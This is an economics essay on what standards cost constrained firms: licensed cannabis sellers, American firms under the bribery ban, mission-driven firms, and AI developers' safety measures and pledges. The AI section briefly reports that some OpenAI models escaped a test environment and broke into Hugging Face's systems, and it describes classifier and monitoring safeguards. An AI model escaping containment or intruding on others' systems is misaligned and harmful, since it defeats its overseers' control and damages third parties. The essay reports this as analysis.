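### Licensed and unlicensed cannabis in California

When California opened its licensed market for recreational cannabis in 2018, it already had a large illegal one. ERA Economics' *California Cannabis Market Outlook* (2025), a report for the state's regulator, estimates that licensed sellers supplied 25% of the cannabis Californians consumed in 2019, 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2024. The 2024 estimate has a wide range, 29% to 54%, because people underreport their drug use in surveys. The unlicensed share includes some cannabis that people grew at home.

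Licensed cannabis firms face a cost disadvantage far larger than the few percent that pollution rules cost most factories. State excise taxes and license fees come to about 77.5% of the wholesale value of licensed cannabis, compared with 29.5% for tobacco and 8.4% for alcohol. At 2024's average wholesale price of $721 a pound, that is about $559 a pound. An eighth of an ounce of flower averaged $22.72 before tax in mid-2024, and a 15% excise tax plus a sales tax of, say, 9% would raise that to $28.48. Local taxes, laboratory tests and other compliance costs add to this. Reason Foundation (2022), which campaigns for lower taxes, put the total as high as $1,441 a pound in some places before the state suspended its tax on growers.

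Unlicensed growers also bear a cost, because officials destroy some of their plants, but it is much smaller. ERA Economics estimates that they lose 7.5% to 18.3% of their crop this way. To bring 100 pounds to market, a grower must plant enough for 108 to 122 pounds, which adds 8% to 22% to the cost of growing. If illegal growers sold at cost, officials would have to destroy about 44% of the crop to match a 77.5% tax. This rough comparison leaves out fines, prison and seizures of finished products.

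In July 2022 the state suspended its tax on growers, which had been $161 a pound, or about an eighth of the previous year's wholesale price. Licensed sellers' share of the market hardly changed over the next two years. Wholesale prices were collapsing at the time, and ERA Economics thinks the suspension may have lowered them by more than $161 a pound, so the savings probably went to shops, distributors and customers. Licensed sellers might have lost share without the cut.

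Obeying the law lets licensed sellers offer tested products with a known dose and sell them openly in shops. This advantage is limited because many customers can't easily get to a shop. According to the California Legislature's *Department of Cannabis Control* (2025), cities and counties may ban cannabis businesses altogether. In October 2024 the state had 1,584 licensed retailers, or one for every 19,000 adults. The figure in Filter's *97 Percent of Seized Marijuana Is From Counties That Ban Growing* covers illegal cannabis seized outside city limits. It suggests a link between bans and illegal growing, though it partly reflects where officials chose to look.

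The law also keeps licensed growers from reaching the scale that registered firms have in poor countries, because it bars them from selling outside California. ERA Economics estimates that illegal growers produce about 11.4 million pounds a year, eight times the licensed crop, and ship most of it to other states. Licensed growers also pay to police these rivals, because license fees fund most of the regulator's enforcement.

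Licensed output has kept growing, from 0.84 million pounds in 2020 to 1.43 million in 2024, but revenue has fallen with prices. MJBizDaily's *California cannabis sales dip below $4 billion amid tax turmoil* (2026) reports sales of $3.9 billion in 2025, down from $4.2 billion, although the number of items sold fell by less than 1%. In July 2025 the excise tax rose to 19% to replace the revenue from the suspended growers' tax, but the state reversed the increase in October. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California’s legal cannabis market generates $8.4 billion for Californians* (2026) reports excise and sales tax receipts of $261.7 million for the second quarter of 2026. That implies quarterly sales of roughly $1 billion, close to the 2025 pace, so the decline may have stopped.

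### American firms and foreign bribes

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which banned its companies from bribing foreign officials to win business. The law did not stop their foreign rivals from paying bribes. Germany and France even let companies deduct such bribes from their taxable income until the late 1990s.

In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines studied how the US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which banned bribing foreign officials, affected American business abroad. He examined investment, capital per worker, joint ventures and aircraft exports. After 1977, American business did worse by these four measures in countries where bribery was common. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery, since others could pay the bribes instead.

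There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Corrupt countries also had debt crises and revolutions around 1980, which could have scared off investors of any nationality. Shang-Jin Wei's *How Taxing Is Corruption on International Investors?* (2000) compared American investors with those from other rich countries, using data from before those countries had their own bans. Americans avoided corrupt countries, but no more than the others did. John Graham found no clear loss of American exports in the law's first years. The government also brought very few cases before the 2000s, so some companies may have kept paying bribes.

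The ban may even have saved some companies money. An official who demands a bribe for a permit, as in Shleifer's example, raises the firm's costs. If he knows that an American manager could go to prison for paying, he may not ask. This compensating advantage comes directly from the law, but it does not help against a rival who wins a contract with a bribe.

American companies and their government therefore wanted the same rule for everyone. Members of the OECD and several other countries signed a convention against foreign bribery in 1997, and it took effect in 1999. China and India didn't sign, and many signatories were slow to prosecute anyone.

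Britain passed a much stricter law, the Bribery Act, in 2010. Stefan Zeume used it in *Bribes and Firm Value* (2017) to test whether the ability to bribe is worth money to companies. When the law passed, British companies with business in corrupt regions lost share value relative to other British companies. They later expanded less in those regions, and their sales there grew more slowly. This is stronger evidence than Hines's, because it compares companies facing the same law at the same time but with different exposure to corruption. The fall in share prices also suggests that the 1997 convention hadn't stopped British companies from bribing, or investors would have seen little to lose.

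In February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery, saying that excessive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. In June the Justice Department issued guidelines that let cases resume but gave priority to certain kinds, including bribery that had deprived identifiable American companies of a fair chance to compete. The law was now partly directed at the rivals it had once failed to reach. In November 2025 a Guatemalan telephone company agreed to pay about $118 million to settle a bribery case.

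Bribery remained illegal during the pause, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge, so a later administration could still prosecute a company that paid a bribe in 2025. Britain, France and Switzerland also formed a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025. A cautious company therefore had good reason to keep its controls, although one that cared only about its next contract might have dropped them.

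### Where the advantage came from

| Constrained firms | How they did | Their main advantage | Did it come from obeying the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered firms in poor countries | Far ahead of most informal firms | Better managers, more capital | Mostly not |
| American banks | Lost about 20 points of mortgage share in eight years | Insured deposits | Yes, as part of being a regulated bank |
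| Licensed cannabis sellers | Stuck at around 38% of consumption | Tested products, legal shops | Yes |
| American firms under the bribery ban | Probably lost some business in corrupt countries | Their products and technology | Mostly not |

Obeying the law contributed least to the success of the firms that did best. Registered firms outperform informal ones because they have better managers, and would presumably do so by a wider margin if they paid no tax. Banks and licensed cannabis sellers did benefit from complying, but the benefits didn't help enough where they were needed. Four cases are too few for a general rule, but they give little support to the idea that the benefits of obeying the law usually cover the costs.

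Law-abiding firms may have an advantage that doesn't come from obeying the law. Such an advantage can still sustain a standard for a long time, provided that someone makes the stronger firms obey. But unconstrained firms can gain the advantage instead. In mortgages, the unconstrained lenders had the better technology, and in cannabis, the unlicensed growers have the larger market. Registered firms might also lose their lead if a well-run informal firm could stay hidden while it grew.

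Law-abiding firms also lose more business when their rivals sell similar products. A poor household buying a crude chair would not buy from a modern factory anyway, so the factory loses little when an informal workshop evades taxes. Banks and nonbanks offer borrowers much the same mortgage, and even a modest difference in regulation moved a large share of that business. California's licensed sellers have kept more than a third of their market under a much heavier burden, probably because some customers will pay for a legal shop and a tested product.

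## Mission-driven firms and who pays for their standards

A mission-driven firm has owners or a charter that commit it to a goal for which it will give up profit. Such a firm can be hard to recognize from the outside. Suppose three tanneries treat their waste, one because the law requires it, one because customers pay extra for clean leather, and one because its owner cares about the river. If the law lapses and the customers lose interest, only the third tannery will keep treating its waste.

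She still needs someone to cover the cost. If treatment adds $5 to the cost of a hide, customers might pay $2 more for the leather, workers might accept $1 less per hide in wages, and she might take $2 less in profit. If any of them stops contributing, the others have to make up the difference or the treatment stops.

### Customers

In a 2006 survey, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least $1 a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee. The label certifies that farmers received a minimum price and that farms used no forced or child labor. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira's *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* tested what shoppers actually do, using two popular coffees in 26 New England supermarkets.

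For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the coffee bins, while the others used a similar label with only the brand name. Then the stores swapped labels. In a separate experiment, all the bins carried a Fair Trade label, but half the stores charged $1 a pound more, with a sign explaining that the higher price supported Fair Trade.

| | French Roast | Cheaper blend |
|---|---|---|
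| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Change in sales from the label alone | +8% | +13% |
| Change in sales when the labeled coffee cost $1 more | +2% | Down by more than 30% |

Sales of the two coffees together fell by about 17% after the price rise. The French Roast figure is imprecise, so a drop of up to 13% would also fit the data. Even so, its buyers seem to have cared much less about price than usual, because judging by past promotions, the same increase without the label would have cut sales by about a third. The label had no such effect on the blend, and some of its buyers probably switched to the one other coffee that still cost $10.99.

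The $1 increase was far larger than the cost of the standard, since Fair Trade farmers received about 20 cents a pound over the market price at the time. If the blend's buyers reacted in proportion, a 20-cent increase would have cut its sales by about 6%, which is less than the label added. So a cheap standard might pay for itself even among thrifty shoppers, while an expensive one would drive many of them away. American shops rarely test this, because most charge the same for Fair Trade coffee as for similar coffee without the label.

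The stores were in fairly prosperous areas, and Fair Trade had only about 3% of the American retail coffee market, so these shoppers may have been unusually willing to pay. In an earlier experiment by Hiscox in a New York store, sales of goods with a fair-labor label rose by 16% to 33% even though the store had raised their prices by 10% to 20%. But Hainmueller and colleagues, including Hiscox, later wrote that earlier experiments like this one could not separate the effect of a label from other differences between products or changes over time.

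Customers will also pay for a standard only if they believe the firm meets it. They can't tell from the taste of a product how much the farmer earned, so a rival can make the same claim without paying farmers more unless an independent body checks it.

### Workers

Some people will work for less at a firm they admire. In experiments Vanessa Burbano published in 2016, people on two online job marketplaces asked for lower pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility.

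Heads of American nonprofit hospitals also earn less than heads of for-profit hospitals of similar size, according to research cited in *Does Managed Care Change the Management of Nonprofit Hospitals?* (Bertrand, Hallock and Arnould, 2005). One study found that pay at publicly traded hospital companies was about twice the nonprofit level. Not all of that difference is a sacrifice for the mission, because for-profit hospitals pay larger bonuses, which make income less certain, and nonprofit managers may receive perks that the pay data don't include.

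An executive's pay cut also covers very little. The nonprofit hospitals in the study spent an average of $113 million a year and paid their top manager $241,000. If the manager had worked for free, the hospital would have saved 0.2% of its costs. To pay for its standards, a firm needs its whole workforce to accept much lower pay. In the American industries that spent the most on pollution control, that spending was about 3% of sales and labor costs were 16%, so workers would have had to take a pay cut of about 19% to cover it.

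### Investors and owners

Investors sometimes accept lower returns too. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda estimated that investors in venture capital funds that pursue a social goal as well as a profit accept returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points a year lower than they would expect from an ordinary fund.

Those investors can change their minds when the next fund comes along, but some owners can't. In Denmark, founders have often given their companies to industrial foundations, independent nonprofits whose main purpose is to preserve the business. A foundation has no shareholders to demand dividends and no heirs who might want to sell. *Industrial Foundations and Danish Society* (2012) estimates that foundation-owned companies make up 5% to 10% of the Danish economy, and that the foundations give away about 0.5% of the country's GDP each year, mostly for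 research.

Foundation-owned companies last a long time. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish firms and estimated that 30% survive past the age of 40, compared with 10% of the others. But a founder typically sets up a foundation only after the company has succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison starts at age 30. Of the firms still in business at that age, 70% of the foundation-owned ones reached 60, compared with 20% of the others.

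That gap is large, but the foundations may not have caused it, because founders may choose this form of ownership for companies that are already stable. Foundation-owned firms also closed or merged no less often than family firms once the researchers adjusted for size and profitability. The study also has a possible conflict of interest, because nine industrial foundations helped to fund it, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum*.

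A more basic problem is that the foundations may not be giving up any profit. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) found that foundation-owned companies among Denmark's 300 largest did slightly better than the rest. Their charitable giving comes out of profits they have already made. A tannery that pollutes a river and donates its dividends to a hospital does some good, but its costs are no higher than those of other tanneries. The Danish record is therefore good evidence that patient owners can keep a company alive, but much weaker evidence that they can sustain a costly way of making its products.

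### When for-profit rivals move in

Slightly under two thirds of general hospitals in American cities are nonprofit. They often also rely on patients whose treatment makes money to fund care that loses it. Suppose a nonprofit hospital earns $10 million a year from heart surgery and spends it all on emergency psychiatric care, which loses money. A for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes 30% of the heart patients. The nonprofit now has only $7 million a year for psychiatric care, even if its board cares about psychiatric patients as much as before.

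Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, found that nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer profitable services and less likely to offer unprofitable ones where for-profits had a large share of the market. If their goal had been to meet the whole community's needs, they should have added unprofitable services to fill the gaps their rivals left. Their operating margins didn't vary with the for-profits' share, which is what one would expect if they spend whatever they earn on care. For-profits may choose different kinds of towns, which would distort the comparison, but several checks for this gave similar results.

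Lost income may not be the whole explanation. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan (2002) studied how hospitals responded when a policy change altered their financial incentives. Nonprofits with many for-profits nearby responded more strongly than other nonprofits, and differences in their finances didn't account for this. Duggan concluded that nonprofits imitate the for-profits they compete with. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that nonprofits may need shelter from intense for-profit competition to behave differently from for-profits.

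Pressure from buyers can have a similar effect. In the 1990s American hospitals faced more and more health maintenance organizations (HMOs), insurers that bargained hard over prices. Bertrand and colleagues tracked top managers at about 1,500 nonprofit hospitals between 1992 and 1996. In areas where HMOs had an above-average share of the market, 17% of managers at the less profitable hospitals left each year, compared with 12.9% at the more profitable ones. Elsewhere the gap was much smaller, with rates of 13.3% and 11.7%.

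Boards also tied pay more closely to profit where HMOs were strong, but only modestly. If one hospital faced an HMO share 10 percentage points higher than another, its manager earned an extra 0.66% for each percentage point she added to the return on assets, or about $1,600 at the average salary. Hospitals that spent more on each patient also paid their managers more, and managers who provided good care were no more likely to lose their jobs. A board that cares about its mission might make the same changes, since a hospital has to stay solvent to keep treating patients.

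An earlier version of the study, *Does Managed Care Change the Mission of Nonprofit Hospitals?* by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, found that public donations fell as HMOs' market share rose. The researchers took this as a sign that donors thought the mission had weakened. If so, a hospital under financial pressure can lose donors who were helping to pay for its standards.

### Losing the mission by selling the firm

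An owner who takes $2 less profit on every hide can keep a clean tannery going for decades. If she sells it to someone who wants the usual return, the buyer has to make up the $2, and the easiest way is to treat less of the waste.

American nursing homes show how much a change of owner can matter, though the homes in the main study were already run for profit. That study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024), examined purchases by private equity firms, which buy businesses and usually aim to resell them at a profit within a few years. These firms bought 1,674 of about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017.

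After private equity firms bought nursing homes, the homes admitted healthier patients, which hid most of the increase in deaths. A simple comparison showed deaths rising by only 2%. Because most patients choose a home nearby, the researchers could use the distance from each patient's house to separate the effect of ownership from the effect of who was admitted. They found that going to a home owned by private equity raised a Medicare patient's chance of dying during a short stay or in the 90 days after it by 11%, which is very roughly two more deaths for every 100 patients. A 2021 draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, had put the increase at 10%, or about 20,150 deaths over twelve years.

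The homes stayed open, but front-line nursing assistants spent 3% fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than tripled. Families rarely punish a home for poor care, because they respond little to published ratings, and the government supplies about 75% of the average home's revenue. Competition may still help. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that found private equity owners made more nurses available in competitive markets and fewer in concentrated ones.

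A company that is being sold can try to protect its mission by contract. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board oversee the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling ice cream there. The board sued and later settled, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza.

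Ben & Jerry's co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum soon announced a nine-year term limit for the independent board, which made its chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible to stay. The sale contract had let the mission's defenders go to court for 25 years, which is more than most sellers get, but the owner they were arguing with could change the rules about who sat on the board.

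### Stock-market pressure and the law

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, came under investor pressure without being sold. In 2012 it became a certified B Corp, a label the nonprofit B Lab gives to companies that score well on their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. Etsy went public in 2015, and its share price soon fell. In 2017 an activist investor demanded changes, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company cut about a fifth of its staff. To keep its certification, Etsy would have had to become a benefit corporation, a legal form for companies with a public purpose. It declined, and the certification lapsed at the end of the year.

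Losing a certificate doesn't prove that a company behaves worse. Etsy, for example, began paying in 2019 to offset the carbon emissions from its sellers' shipping. But after 2017 it no longer had to meet B Lab's standard, and its managers answered to investors who could sell their shares or replace the board.

Craigslist, a classified-ads website, shows that owners with a mission can forgo profit if they hold a majority of the shares. It charged for very few ads, although it could have earned much more. Its two main owners let eBay acquire 28% of the shares, and when eBay launched a competing site, they took three steps to limit its influence. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down two of them, ruling that the directors of an ordinary for-profit corporation could not use such defenses to protect a policy of not seeking profit for shareholders. But the ruling didn't force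 craigslist to charge for more ads, and the two men still controlled the company. In 2015, craigslist bought back eBay's shares.

Delaware created its own kind of benefit corporation in 2013, a form that Anthropic and OpenAI now use. Directors of these companies must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. A board that turns down profit for its mission is therefore much safer from a lawsuit than the directors of craigslist were.

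The law gives the mission much less protection from shareholders who don't share it:

- Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less. People who live downstream of a tannery can't sue under this law.
- Judges defer to directors who make an informed decision and have no personal stake in it, so a board can give the public benefit fairly little weight.
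- Shareholders still elect the directors. Since 2020, a simple majority of the shares has usually been enough to drop the public purpose altogether.

So benefit corporation law mainly helps owners who already want to give up profit. A Danish foundation is harder to undo, because its charter ties it to the company and it normally can't dissolve while its purpose remains valid.

### Famous survivors and survival rates

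People tend to hear about the mission-driven firms that lasted. Suppose 100 tanneries that treat their waste open in the same year. Twenty years later, 60 have closed, 30 are open but no longer treat their waste, and 10 still do. A magazine article about tanneries that treat their waste would feature some of those 10 and make the mission look like a sound business plan. A study of business closures would report a 40% survival rate, even though only 10% of the original firms kept their standard.

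No study seems to have measured that last figure for mission-driven firms in general. Thomsen and colleagues come closest to a survival rate, but they count companies regardless of their standards. *Does the profit motive make Jack nimble?* covers the entry and exit of all American hospitals from 1984 to 2000, and tests a model in which nonprofits are slower than for-profits to enter or exit. Entry and exit don't capture cases where a nonprofit hospital stays open but closes its psychiatric ward.

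Ownership figures can mislead in the same way. Horwitz and Nichols report that the nonprofit share of American hospitals stayed fairly stable from 1988 to 2005, although some converted to for-profit. A stable share doesn't show whether the remaining nonprofits kept up their unprofitable services.

A better study would follow every firm that adopted a mission in a given year, including those that later closed, were sold or changed their charters. Benefit corporations would be a convenient group because state records show when each one adopted its public purpose and whether it later dropped it. Researchers would still have to find out how each company behaved, since a board can ignore a purpose for years without removing it from the charter.

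## What alignment costs AI developers, and how they have acted under competition

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI are both benefit corporations that describe safety as part of their mission. They have published figures for the burden of some of their safety measures, and they have changed their safety promises while competing with each other. Like other constrained firms, they bear several kinds of burden: extra computing, lost ability, delays and refused business.

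### Extra computing

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads conversations and blocks dangerous ones, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's 2025 classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and made its model refuse about one more harmless question in every 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these drawbacks made the system less practical to deploy.

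By January 2026 these researchers, who work at Anthropic, had cut the extra computing to about 1% and wrongful refusals to one in 2,000. Much of the saving came from using careful checks only where they were needed. If a careful check costs 3 cents and a quick one costs 1 cent, checking 1,000 conversations carefully costs $30. A quick check of all 1,000, followed by a careful check of the 100 that look suspicious, costs $13. The researchers then replaced the quick check with a probe, a detector that needs almost no extra computing because it reads signals the main model has already computed while writing its answer. The new system was also harder to trick.

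OpenAI's newest safeguards require much more computing. In July 2026, some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If half of a company's computing needed monitoring, its total computing use would rise by 10%.

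OpenAI's monitoring is closer to an alignment tax in the strict sense, because it looks for a model doing things that nobody asked for. Anthropic's classifiers mostly stop customers from misusing a model that may be doing what they ask.

### Lost ability

Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on reasoning as

tax = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)),

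where *J* is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model afterward. A model that scores 80% before and 77% after has paid a tax of 3 points. One whose score rises has paid nothing.

The alignment tax was large in early experiments. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that two reasoning models lost about 15 points of accuracy after training to refuse harmful requests. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes much of this damage to the training examples, which usually come from people or another model and don't match how the model being trained reasons. For one set of refusal examples, rewriting them to match raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% compared with ordinary training. But ordinary training had already damaged the model used for comparison, so the gain doesn't show that the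 tax fell to zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies still left a slight loss.

Safeguards outside the model can also reduce the capability customers get. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. When classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions, but the effect varied widely among users. The classifiers diverted most biology and chemistry requests, so a drug researcher got little of Fable 5's added capability, while an accountant might never have noticed the safeguard.

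An August update cut the biology diversions by about 85%, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. For that line of business, the alignment tax was still close to total, although Anthropic planned to give vetted researchers looser safeguards.

### Delay, and a comparison with other firms

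Anthropic gave selected partners an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5 in April 2026, but didn't release Fable 5 to everyone until June, when it judged its safeguards strong enough. Two months is a long time in this market. Fable 5 was the company's latest public model for only about three months before Fable 5.1 replaced it on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

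Anthropic shortened the wait by accepting crude biology filters. It says refining them first would have taken further "weeks or months". A developer can therefore shorten a delay by giving up more of the model's ability, so adding the largest possible delay to the largest possible loss of ability would overstate the total alignment tax.

OpenAI's clearest delay came in August 2026, when it paused one kind of training for two weeks (about 4% of a year) on the models it planned to release. This doesn't count delays to its largest planned training run, which was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause, or to many smaller projects that had to wait for more secure computers.

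Other delays come from governments rather than a developer's own standards. In June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5 (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and the company disabled both for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers began regaining access on July 1. Because the government imposed this delay, it isn't evidence of what Anthropic will give up by choice.

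| Cost | Size | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Computing for customers |
| Anthropic's classifiers, January 2026 | About 1% | Computing for customers |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | The computing it monitors |
| Fable 5 requests sent to a weaker model | Under 5% | Sessions |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | About 4% | A year of the paused training |
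| Pollution control, all US manufacturers | 0.4% | Output |
| Pollution control, ten most burdened industries | About 3% | Sales |
| Clean Air Act, heavy polluters in listed counties | 4.8% | Productivity |

These percentages measure different things, so they can only be compared roughly. If computing is half of a developer's costs, the 2025 classifiers raised its total costs by about 12%, far more than pollution control adds to most factories' costs. The 2026 version raises them by about 0.5%, which is close to what pollution control adds for American manufacturers on average.

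The table leaves out researchers' salaries and the business that developers refuse. A bigger limitation is that all its AI figures are for current models. The cost of the classifiers fell within a year, but Fable 5 then needed much broader ones because it could do more damage. The total cost of safeguards can therefore rise even when the cost of a particular safeguard falls. Nobody has measured the cost of aligning a system far more capable than the people overseeing it.

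### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

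The clause drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, according to Fortune (2025). The clause is close to the definition of a race to the bottom, with a company in place of a government. Its condition about overall risk makes it more defensible for some harms than for others. If a rival's model already explains how to make a poison, a second model that explains it may add little danger. But a second AI system that pursues its own goals adds a separate danger, as a second tannery adds more waste to a river.

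In its most visible decision since then, however, OpenAI accepted a delay that its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. In August 2026 OpenAI found that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The framework committed it to pausing development at that level, and Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, which required stronger safeguards.

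The pause is only modest evidence that OpenAI would accept a serious competitive loss for the sake of safety. It was short, and it followed the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI said it wasn't reacting to that incident specifically. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. Employees may also have had some influence on the decision. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

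OpenAI later said that pausing was a competitive disadvantage, and it asked for shared rules requiring every leading developer to prove its safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The German carmakers that already met strict exhaust limits had the same reason to want their competitors held to those limits.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

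GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires published risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and nonbinding safety goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on.

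Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- **Little government action.** Politicians had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth.
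- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A RAND report had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

Competition was also part of the explanation. According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

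This argument has some merit. A clean tannery that closes does not help the river if a polluting one takes its customers. Anthropic can also claim some influence on its rivals, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. However, every developer that thinks it is more careful than the others can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause when rivals were moving fast, which is when such a promise matters most.

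Anthropic says that the safeguards it had already adopted came at "reasonable costs". So it gave up the pledge because of possible future costs, much as the EU cut back its due diligence law before any company had to comply. Its decision is therefore fairly strong evidence that expected competition can weaken a promise, but weak evidence about how Anthropic would treat a safeguard already in use.

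The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and that some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. If that view spreads, developers will find it harder to reassure one another that they will all hold back.

### The November statement

The criticism became more public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, with a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It says the company warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", and accuses it of using its safety reputation to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it.

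The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, the leaders of several groups that want to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what the company should do instead. A few signatories have founded other AI companies and may have a commercial interest in the matter, though that doesn't make the charges false.

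Critics are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, at least the promise to pause, but it hardly did so quietly, since it published a long explanation the same day. Whether the company is racing recklessly depends on whether a careful developer does more good by staying at the front of AI development than by stopping, which is disputed. Anthropic says its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed.

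The statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but it singles out Anthropic because of its safety branding. A company that had never made safety promises would have avoided this criticism. It is reasonable to hold developers to their promises, but doing so gives other developers a reason to promise less.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

On the day Anthropic published its weaker policy, it was also under pressure to give up a different restriction. Its contracts allowed many national security uses of its Claude models but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion:

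- In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term.
- On February 26 Anthropic refused.
- On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

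The department wanted the law, rather than a supplier's contract, to limit how it used AI, while Anthropic wanted to keep two limits of its own. The cost of keeping them was one of content, in Carlsmith's sense, because no technical improvement could have made the prohibited uses acceptable to Anthropic.

Besides ending the business relationship, the government ordered other federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. On August 27 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, permanently blocked those measures but left the department free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

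On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the department could exclude Claude from its own supply chain under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in the department's systems, including those run by contractors. Anthropic was considering its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The rulings dealt with different measures, but the judges also disagreed about whether Claude was a real threat.

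Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the customer. It may not have prevented the uses it objected to, because the department can buy from a developer that accepts the department's terms. Some or all of the harm would then still occur through that developer.

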